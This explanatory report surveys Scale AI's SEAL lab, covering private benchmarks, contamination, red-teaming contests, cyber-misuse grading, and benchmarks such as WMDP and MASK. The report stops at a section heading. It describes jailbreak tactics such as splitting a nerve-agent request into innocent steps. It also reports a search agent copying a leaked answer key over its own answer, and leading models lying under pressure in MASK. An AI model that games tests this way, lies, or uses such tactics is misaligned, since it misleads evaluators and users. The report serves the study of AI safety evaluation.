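# Scale AI's SEAL: testing and red-teaming as a route to AI safety

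## What is SEAL, and how was its testing supposed to make AI safer?

The San Francisco company Scale AI opened SEAL, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, on 8 November 2023 to test large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote tests, published rankings of models and tried to provoke models into harmful behaviour. In March 2026 Scale extended the lab into a wider research group, Scale Labs.

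Alexandr Wang founded Scale in 2016, and the company grew by selling data to AI developers. Its workers label images for self-driving cars and grade chatbots' answers, and developers train their models on the results. In his *Written Statement* to a US Senate forum, Wang (2023) named OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, General Motors, Toyota and the Department of Defense as customers. Scale has since moved towards finished software. By the summer of 2026, after Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired Wang, the company expected its business in AI applications for companies and governments to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

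In August 2023 Scale AI launched a paid "test and evaluation" service for language models, which OpenAI was already using. An accompanying essay, Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision*, gave a commercial reason for the service, saying that Scale's mission was to speed up AI applications and that unmanaged risks could set that progress back. Three months later the company added SEAL, a lab for testing, and hired Summer Yue to run it as Director of Safety and Standards. At Google DeepMind, Yue had led research for the chatbot Bard on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

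The "A" in the lab's name has stood for both "Analysis" and "Alignment". McKay reported the opening of a Safety, Evaluations and Analysis Lab in *Scale AI Launches New Safety Lab to Advance AI Evaluations*. Wang also used "Analysis" when he addressed the Senate forum a month later, and the word still appears on one of Scale AI's sales pages. The founding announcement now says "Alignment", the field's word for getting an AI system to act as people intend, but its web address still contains "analysis", so Scale probably changed the name and edited the page afterwards.

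### Some terms

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand school arithmetic problems with one point for each right answer. Contamination is a model's exposure to the questions or answers, in training or during the test itself. If someone posts the problems and their solutions online, and a developer then trains a model on text from the web, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out, which raises its score without improving its arithmetic.

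One remedy is a private test, whose owner withholds the questions from the public and from model developers. The owner of the arithmetic test, for example, would write a thousand new problems and publish only the scores. Scale used tests of this kind for its SEAL Leaderboards, the public rankings it opened in May 2024.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. For example, a chemist might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, get a refusal, and then ask again in innocent-looking steps. In August 2023 Scale supplied the platform for a public red-teaming contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. The White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) called the contest proof that outside red-teaming can uncover new risks, though the organisers were still analysing the results.

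A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not build. METR and Apollo Research, for instance, have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

### What Scale wanted to fix

Developers in 2023 mostly wrote their own safety guidelines and scoring criteria, and many then paid Scale AI's experts to apply them. In its founding announcement, *SEAL* (2023), Scale AI listed three faults in this arrangement. Writing guidelines from scratch and applying them consistently takes a lot of work, which slows developers down. Companies also write them with little outside comment, so they may overlook important dangers. And different companies write similar rules that vary in small ways. Suppose two developers both forbid medical advice, but only one of them counts a general remark about dosage as a violation. The same answer then passes at one company and fails at the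 other, and nobody outside can compare the two results.

Scale hoped to become a shared supplier of tests, which would ease all three complaints, though the first concerns efficiency more than safety. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from a Stanford project with nothing to sell, supports the diagnosis. It found a year later that safety testing was largely unstandardised and that the results of outside tests were often opaque. It cited a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and testers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. These findings support the complaint about inconsistency but do not settle whether a company should own the common tests.

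SEAL's research agenda had four parts. The lab would build benchmarks and measure how consistent their results were when repeated. It would develop model-assisted red-teaming, in which one AI model generates attacks on another so that human testers can cover more. It would build automated raters, language models that grade answers in place of people. It would also develop aids for human raters, such as a model that points out flaws in an answer before a person scores it. Scale planned to start with the dangers it considered clearest in President Biden's executive order on AI, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive AI-generated content.

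*LLM Test and Evaluation*, a 2023 paper by Scale's researchers, had already reported that a system combining people and AI models matched human preferences 86% of the time while giving the models up to 20% of the rating work. People did the rest, and supplying human raters was part of Scale's business.

### The argument in five steps

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an activity should bring about a result. Scale's is scattered across announcements, an essay and Senate testimony. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), which the evaluator Apollo Research published five days after SEAL opened, offers a comparison and is unusually open about what could go wrong. Pieced together, Scale's argument runs as follows.

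1. Tests that nobody can game measure how a model really behaves. Scale states this outright: in Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), the company promised "curated private datasets that can't be gamed". Yue, in *Trustworthy human evaluations for Large Language Models*, a conference talk, gave the reason, which was that models had overfitted to the public question sets, doing better on them than their general ability would warrant. The step assumes that a private test stays private, although testers usually have to send the questions to a commercial model through its developer's own servers. It also assumes that an honest score is a score of the right thing. A secret arithmetic test is still an arithmetic test.

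2. Human experts find failures that automatic tests miss. This too is Scale's stated view. In its 2023 essay the company argued that the best overall judgements of language still need people who know the subject, and that red-teamers should adapt their attacks to what they see from the model, which a fixed list of prompts does not allow. Scale's advice has changed little since. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, still want cybersecurity experts to judge whether the software that an AI agent has written is dangerous. The assumption is that hired experts try roughly what real attackers would try, and that they can still recognise a dangerous answer when the model knows more than they do.

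3. Safety researchers and governments adopt the tests as common standards. Scale announced this as a plan. Wang told the Senate forum that SEAL would work alongside an AI safety consortium at NIST, the US standards agency, and urged Congress to require testing before the Defense Department deploys AI, with $100 million to pay for it. In February 2025 Scale signed a research agreement with NIST's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, as Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, recounts. The step assumes that one test can serve many users, and here Scale's own essay is a little awkward for it. A homework helper for children and a model for military planning should strike different balances between helpfulness and caution, Scale wrote, so regulators should set standards industry by industry. There is also the quality of the standard to think about. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside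 assessment of AI companies, warns that without high standards an audit could turn into "a checkbox exercise".

4. Developers change or delay models because of the results. Scale states the first half. Red-teamers catalogue a harmful behaviour and add it to a set of test prompts, and the developer trains the model further to remove it. Scale even proposed a network through which a third party would warn every participating developer of a weakness in any one company's model. The delay is a reconstruction: Scale described a round of certification before release, with a minimum standard, and a model that fell short would presumably have to wait. All this assumes that further training removes the weakness and not just the examples in the test set, and that a developer will put up with a late release on account of somebody else's score.

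5. Sales of testing pay for the work. This step is a reconstruction from how Scale does business. It announced the general release of its paid evaluation platform in the same post as the SEAL Leaderboards, and it advertises SEAL's research to buyers of its red-teaming service. Apollo Research made the equivalent argument explicitly, writing that profits from auditing could fund better audits. It also named the danger, which is that an auditor with a handful of large customers has good reason to please them. The assumption is that customers will go on paying for results they do not like.

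Scale could carry out the first two steps more or less alone, but the next two depend on governments and developers. Even a very good test won't change the models if no developer acts on it. Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that auditors could only make recommendations, that developers decided whether to follow them, and that in the long run regulators would need the power to enforce safety standards. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests do inform whether the company considers a model ready to deploy. But that is a developer's account of safety testing in general, and it doesn't show how much a test from Scale would influence that decision.

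The delay in step 4 can also conflict with Scale's mission of speeding AI adoption. Testing both speeds adoption and reduces harm when it gives buyers confidence in a model that is in fact safe. But if it reveals a serious danger shortly before a launch, waiting is safer and slows adoption. Scale discusses the first situation much more than the second in its early documents.

### From SEAL to Scale Labs

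The lab's remit widened well before its name changed. A later job advert, Scale AI's *SEAL Research Scientist, Frontier Risk Evaluations*, sought people to test whether AI agents could hack computer systems and whether models could deceive, manipulate or blackmail people. These risks differ considerably from the "clear-cut" problems in the founding announcement and are closer to what many safety researchers fear most. Julian Michael was head of SEAL by April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's contributor page, *Julian Michael* (2025). Michael and Yue both left before the name changed. Scale Labs' list of papers marks their contributions to an October 2025 study as work from their time at Scale.

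On 9 March 2026, *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) set out a mandate with five areas. The first, evaluation, kept much of SEAL's original purpose. The second was agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) and models that handle images or sound as well as text. The third was post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one, together with methods of oversight. The fourth was deployment inside businesses. The fifth, "AI Risk and Oversight Infrastructure", covers stress-testing and measurements that suit national regulators.

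Scale's researchers had published on post-training since 2023 and on agents since 2024, so the reorganisation partly gathered existing work under one name. The combination still matters for SEAL's argument, because the same group now improves models as well as measuring them. In April 2026, Scale Labs reported training an open model on Scale's own data for tool use and then measuring the gain on MCP Atlas, a benchmark that Scale also wrote. This is a natural experiment for a company that sells training data, but one would not expect it from a lab that exists to check other people's models.

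The stated purpose also changed. In 2023 Scale said SEAL would bring transparency and standardisation to safety and compliance. Liu described the new group's work with governments and national research institutes as a way "to further enable their adoption of AI", though the same announcement also included a promise of stronger oversight.

Safety remained part of the group's mandate, but it makes up a small share of what the group publishes. Between the launch and early November 2026, Scale Labs published 22 blog posts. It tagged eleven of them "Agents" and one "Safety & Oversight". The safety post was about a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users in distress. Four posts were about robotics, which does not appear in Liu's five areas.

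Counting by those tags misses some of the safety work. Sehwag's DualChem benchmark tests whether models help with chemistry that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It appeared in October 2026 on Scale's main company blog, under "Policy". The guide to red-teaming for cyber misuse followed in November, under "Enterprise". Three years after opening SEAL, Scale was still testing models for dangerous behaviour and was presenting much of that work to governments and business customers.

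## Do private tests and human red teams find what public tests miss?

By mid-2024, the standard test of school arithmetic for language models was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The best models scored over 95%. But the problems and their solutions had been on the web for three years, so contamination might have raised the scores. To measure this effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a similar private test at Scale, GSM1k, which they describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

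The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Scale's annotators, working without any language model, saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale threw out the problem if the two answers differed. After a further audit, and after removing problems to match the size of GSM8K's answers, Scale had 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems left.

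The team checked in several ways whether the new problems matched those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

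Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models that did worse could do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, for example, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have seen before.

So the public test overstated some models' ability, but contamination explains only part of the difference. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it before, tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But one of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having seen the problems, and the Llemma models' scores hardly dropped even though their training data contained a few of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have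 collected training data resembling the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues give another reason for caution in *Test of Time*. They found that whether scores fall on newer material depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions written by a language model produced very different patterns from fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same texts. This is less of a worry for GSM1k, whose annotators took unusual trouble to copy the original style.

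The most capable models, which are the most likely to be dangerous, scored about the same on the private test as on the public one, so the result is somewhat disappointing for a safety lab. The Scale team thought these models had probably learned to reason well enough that memorised answers no longer made much difference. But the test covered school arithmetic, and memorised answers would help more on questions a model can't yet solve.

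### The SEAL Leaderboards

GSM1k became the maths section of the SEAL Leaderboards, alongside rankings for coding, following instructions and Spanish. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an outside account of the launch, lists 11 models from five developers and gives the size of the question sets as roughly 1,000 examples. Outside maths, human annotators compared two models' answers and marked which was better and by how much, and Scale AI used the results to rank the models the way chess federations rate players. Scale AI interviewed the annotators and gave them tasks with known answers to check their expertise in the subject.

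None of the four rankings was about safety, although harmfulness was one of 16 criteria for the Spanish answers. The maths test was private but still too easy to separate the top two models, which differed by one problem out of 1,205. According to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Claude 3 Opus scored 95.19% and GPT-4 Turbo Preview scored 95.10%.

Keeping the questions private was harder, because the developer of a closed model can keep a copy of whatever Scale sends to its servers. The copy has no answers attached, but a developer could pay people to supply them. Scale's researchers admitted that they had sent out the GSM1k questions this way. They believed that developers don't usually train on such data, but in case they were wrong, they kept a few finished problems that they never sent to anyone. Outsiders can't check whether that belief is right.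 Models that anyone can download don't pose this problem, because Scale can run them on its own machines.

Scale allowed a model onto a leaderboard only if its developer had not had a model tested on those prompts before. For a major launch, Scale might make an exception if it thought the risk was low, but it would grey out the model's entry and note the risk beside it. The rule is sensible but hard to sustain. Once Scale has tested one OpenAI model, the next is ineligible on the same prompts, so Scale must either write new prompts or fill its table with grey entries. Scale promised to refresh the leaderboards several times a year.

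### Looking up the answers

Private questions became more useful once models could search the web, because a model can now look up a public benchmark's answers during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three public benchmarks and logged the pages they retrieved. One benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that Scale helped build. On about 3% of its questions, the agents found a copy of the exam with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and gave that instead.

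When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. Over the whole exam, the drop was only about half a point, but the leading models were close together, with OpenAI's o3 only 2.2 points ahead of its o4-mini. Results on the other two benchmarks were less clear. The agents found copies of about 1% of the questions in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA, where scores on the affected questions were no higher than on the rest.

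Han and colleagues also tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which almost never opened a Hugging Face page. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, pointed out that checking for one website misses answers on forums, question banks and revision sites. They used a language model to judge whether the pages an agent had read gave away the answer. For 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, a public medical benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer.

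How much this raises scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues' headline estimate is an increase of up to 4%, based on 149 medical and scientific questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent they studied most, Alibaba's Tongyi, scored 24.8% on all 149 but 20.8% on the 77 where its searches found no pages related to a benchmark. Those 77 questions may have been harder. On MedQA, the agent instead scored slightly higher on the questions where it found no such pages.

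A private test avoids most of this because its answer key isn't online. But an agent that searches for help with a private question may type part of it into a search engine, which exposes that part to yet another company.

### Private questions, public design

Secrecy also makes a test harder to trust. In the Stanford-led paper *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answer key and scoring rule) private while making its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so) public.

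They take the SAT, the American college admissions test, as their model. The College Board keeps live questions secret, but it publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades, so parents can find out whether a score is meaningful without seeing the questions.

The paper rates several AI benchmarks by this standard, including SEAL and the Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which NIST compares companies' face-recognition software.

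| | SEAL | NIST's face-recognition test |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of the content | High | Medium to high |
| Openness of the design | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Trust in the organisation | Moderate | High |
| Updates | Irregular, with outside review planned | Periodic, with expert oversight |

These are the researchers' own judgements, and they give no formula for making them. They are also a little inconsistent about SEAL, since elsewhere in the paper they praise Scale for sharing its methods openly. Compared with the SAT, SEAL most clearly lacks a validation study. Such a study could show, for example, whether the models at the top of the coding ranking are also the most useful to working programmers.

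NIST has no commercial stake in the results, whereas Scale sells training data to some of the companies it ranks. NIST can also keep its test images in-house because vendors submit their software to the agency. Scale could keep its own tests in-house only if developers handed over their models, which they guard closely.

Truong and colleagues consider poor reproducibility the main scientific drawback of SEAL's approach. Outside researchers cannot rerun the test, see which questions a model got wrong, or check Scale's assurance that no model had seen the prompts. GSM1k was more reproducible than the leaderboards that grew out of it. Its creators published 50 sample problems and the instructions to annotators, and they promised to release their code immediately and the full set by June 2025. Once the full set was released, GSM1k would no longer be a private test, but anyone could check the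 old results.

### Red-teaming in public

The largest public trial of human red-teaming was the 2023 DEF CON contest, which SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised on Scale's platform. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The 21 challenges included getting the model to reveal a credit card number or make a discriminatory statement.

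Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations. They submitted 6,384 apparent successes, of which graders accepted 2,702, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. The contest shows that members of the public, with less than an hour each, could get leading models to misbehave, so finding these failures did not take a specialist. It does not show that people find more than automatic tests do, because nobody ran an automatic test on the same challenges. The later findings report also had authors from Cohere and Google, whose models were in the contest, although they said they had carried out the analysis independently, in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

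After having participants try to break eight chatbots, the organisers changed the format in 2024. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, participants that year worked on a single model and concentrated on how to report its flaws properly, which is closer to what a developer needs.

SEAL's own researchers found that human testers exposed failures that automatic tests had missed. That supports the second step of Scale's argument, at least for the models and testers of the time. The work can be unpleasant, however. In January 2025, contract workers sued Scale and two other firms in a federal court in California, saying that disturbing material had caused them severe psychological harm (Morgante 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability* describes the case as pending, and King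 & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* treats it as separate from the wage claims that Scale has settled.

### Scoring cyber misuse

Red-teamers also need to agree on what counts as a failure. This is hard in cybersecurity because defenders ask for much the same help as attackers. Oathout and colleagues describe Scale's method in their November 2026 guide. A grader first scores the request without looking at the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The grader then scores the response by how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. An explanation of ransomware leaves more to do than a working program, for example, because the user would still have to write the program before aiming it at a target.

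The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. For example, when a model supplies a tool that scans for security holes, Scale treats this as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. A model that refuses a legitimate request has also failed. To catch this, Scale writes four versions of the same topic and checks whether the model grows more cautious as the risk rises.

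In September 2026, Scale gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model produced violations on less than 16%, and the best two on less than 1%.

The procedure behind these figures was simpler than the one the guide recommends. Each prompt was a single message, and a language model decided whether the response was a violation. People wrote the attacks but did not adapt them to the tested model's replies, so the exercise was closer to a benchmark than to a red team. The figures also count only violations, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. We can't tell from them whether the best two models distinguished defenders from attackers or simply refused more often.

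*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Microsoft Research, sets two conditions for comparing such rates. The first is that the rates must describe the same quantity. The paper discusses a published comparison in which one method got a single attempt at each harmful request and the other got 392, with one success enough to count. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The second method would look far more powerful even if it were no better. Scale gave all six models the same prompts, so its figures meet this condition as long as each model also had the same number of attempts.

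The second condition is that the rates must measure what they claim to measure, and here the judge matters. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The expected score is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge can make one of two equally harmful models look considerably safer, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose both models give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, it labels 60% of that model's responses harmful. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, it labels 46% harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which automatic judges often mistook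 one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

Errors by the judge probably don't explain the largest gap in Scale's results. For two equally risky models to score 44% and under 1%, the judge would have to miss nearly all the violations by one of them, or wrongly flag a large share of the harmless answers from the other. A person rereading a few dozen answers should notice an error that large. The order of the closed models is much less certain, since a few points of error could change it. The paper recommends reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model, and a buyer choosing between two closed models on these scores should ask for those figures.

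Scale does better at avoiding another common fault, counting harmless requests as attacks. In one well-known set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts about politics, they thought complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case. Scale's guide recommends grading each request before reading the response, which should catch prompts like these.

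Other critics object mainly to how much companies and regulators expect of red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed the practice and concluded that it is useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Scale's cyber guide mostly avoids this problem because it covers one kind of danger and requires written criteria before testing begins. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, a criticism that applies better to the 1,849 prompts. Attackers increasingly use AI agents that write and run code. Scale advises its clients to test for this, and the results would be better evidence of the danger than the share of single messages that got a bad answer.

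## What did the work with CAIS and governments produce?

Scale built its best-known benchmarks with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, had earlier led the team behind MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that became a standard way to compare language models. CAIS brought a research agenda and a reputation among academics to Scale's existing business of hiring experts and checking their work. The author lists roughly fit this division of roles. A CAIS researcher is listed first on all four of the main joint papers and Hendrycks is a senior author of each, although Scale's staff share the lead authorship of three.

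The two organisations also have personal ties. Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale in November 2024, on a one-dollar salary. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Wang and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Wang was still running Scale at the time. These ties don't make the benchmarks worse, but they mean that CAIS's involvement in a test is not an independent endorsement of Scale's work.

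| Benchmark | What it measures | Size | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (March 2024) | Knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks | 4,157 questions (later descriptions give 3,668) | GPT-4 scored 81.6% in biology, 59.7% in chemistry and 51.8% in cybersecurity |
| Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) | Expert academic knowledge and reasoning | 2,500 questions, plus a private set | Models scored 2.7% to 13.4% |
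| MASK (March 2025) | Lying under pressure | 1,500 examples, 500 of them withheld | Leading models lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases |
| Remote Labor Index (October 2025) | Ability to complete paid freelance projects | 240 projects, 230 of them private | The best agent completed 2.5% |

### Two tests of ability

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. Some questions require translating ancient Palmyrene script from a tombstone or knowing how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird (University of Sydney, 2026). *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026.

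A question could enter the exam only if leading models got it wrong. This filter let in hard questions, but also questions with wrong official answers, because models that answered those correctly were marked wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

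Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded by revising *Humanity's Last Exam* to add their own check, which found 18% expert disagreement on a health-focused subset. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement, so much of the gap between the two audits probably comes from how many experts have to object. If 18% of the official answers in a subject are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 82%. That hardly affected the first results, when no model reached 14%, but it makes small differences between strong models hard to interpret.

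Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* mostly from finished work they bought from freelancers. They recruited 358 people on the platform Upwork, paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work, and discarded more than half of the 550 projects they collected this way. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's result. The work includes architecture, product design and game development. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

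An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues considered detailed marking schemes but found that a design could satisfy every item on such a scheme and still look unprofessional.

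The best agent's 2.5% was equivalent to about six projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which would be about 95 of the 230 private projects. The index leaves out some remote work, including back-end programming and jobs that require talking to the client, and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Still, a rise this large on a mostly private test is good evidence that agents have become much better at paid work. A government worried about unemployment would want to know that, but completing more projects does not make a model safer.

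### Dangerous knowledge

A public exam on making biological weapons would be a guide to making them, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests closely related knowledge instead. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. For example, a question about making known pathogens more transmissible stands in for knowledge of how to design new ones. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop.

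To test the substitute, the team used 122 biology questions that it had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, which is encouraging, though two models is a small sample.

Li and colleagues also wanted to remove dangerous knowledge from models, which they call unlearning. A model trained to refuse a question still knows the answer, and a clever prompt may get it out. Their method starts with a topic such as bioterrorism. It compares the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) when a prompt tells it that it is a novice on the topic and when a prompt tells it that it is an expert. The difference between the two gives a direction towards ignorance. Further training then minimises

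L = L_forget + α × L_retain.

The first term is small when the model processes dangerous text as the "novice" would. The second is small when the model's activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia change little. The number α sets the second term's weight.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% accuracy on the biology questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, but its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so a medical student would have lost much legitimate help. Further training also restored the cybersecurity knowledge that the team had removed from another open model. The method is therefore more promising for closed models, whose developers control any further training.

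A low WMDP score is more informative about danger than a high one. A model that doesn't know the facts probably can't help much with a weapon. A model that does know them may still be unable to combine them into a working plan, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Honesty under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure only cases where a model knows the truth and says something else. Many tests of "truthfulness" check only whether a model's answers are correct, which doesn't distinguish these cases from honest mistakes.

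The researchers test whether a model will lie about a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They first put the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement for someone who wants a better figure. In separate prompts, they ask neutrally about the same fact several times, in different ways, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares them. If the model contradicts its belief, that counts as a lie. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automatic procedure matched the human labels 86.4% of the time.

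None of the leading models in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Many responses were evasive, and evasions don't count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. Some prompts also ask for text that would mislead other people rather than the user. Writing it is closer to obeying a bad instruction than to deceiving the person who gave it. Developers should want to prevent both, but each may require different training.

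### Do the safety scores measure safety?

Ren had already worked on this question with other researchers at CAIS and several universities, none of them from Scale. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argued that many safety benchmarks mostly measure ability, so developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

The researchers used the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated a single capability score for each model from the combination of test scores that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark.

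Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose with models' general capabilities. The rank correlation with capabilities was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises right and wrong in everyday situations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A developer could improve on both by training a larger model, even if that model was no more inclined to behave well. But more capable models tended to do worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear (correlation −0.67).

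Scale's work with CAIS has mixed results on the same check. Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index are tests of ability, and the papers describe them that way. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam probably correlate closely with general ability, as did scores on GPQA, an earlier set of difficult science questions, where the correlation was 0.78.

MASK does better, because making models bigger did not by itself improve their scores. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). A developer with a good result on MASK has therefore probably done something else right. However, a test can be unrelated to ability and still measure honesty badly, and MASK's reward for evasiveness remains a problem.

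When Ren and colleagues counted dangerous knowledge on WMDP as a lower safety score, its correlations with capability ranged from −0.81 to −0.88. They concluded that developers could not easily use WMDP for safetywashing, since a more capable model scores worse. This is right, but correlations that strong also mean that WMDP ranks models by danger in nearly the same order as a general test would rank them by ability, so it adds little when comparing the danger of different models. It is more useful for testing one model before and after an attempt to remove its dangerous knowledge.

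### The agreement with the US government

Scale's involvement in US government testing began before SEAL opened. In September 2023 it was one of eight companies that joined the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, which included testing systems before release. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Scale a one-year contract to develop methods for testing language models for military use. In March 2025 Michael Kratsios, previously a managing director at Scale, became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

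The February 2025 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was more ambitious. Scale AI announced that developers of any size would be able to test a model once with Scale and, if they wished, share the results with a network of AI safety institutes around the world. The government would help create the tests and Scale would run them, so the government would not have to build its own testing operation. Scale promised details for interested companies "in the coming weeks". It said the tests could cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and that developers could use the results to improve their models' performance before release. By the standards of *Safetywashing*, the plan was mostly to test ability rather than safety.

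The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, appeared 20 months later and tests chemistry rather than mathematics. The government picked the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Chemistry was probably the better choice for safety. But Scale ran the test on models itself, with officials advising on its scope, and the announcement does not describe any developer using the promised route to test once and share the results. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company couldn't give details of its other work with the centre.

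### What DualChem found

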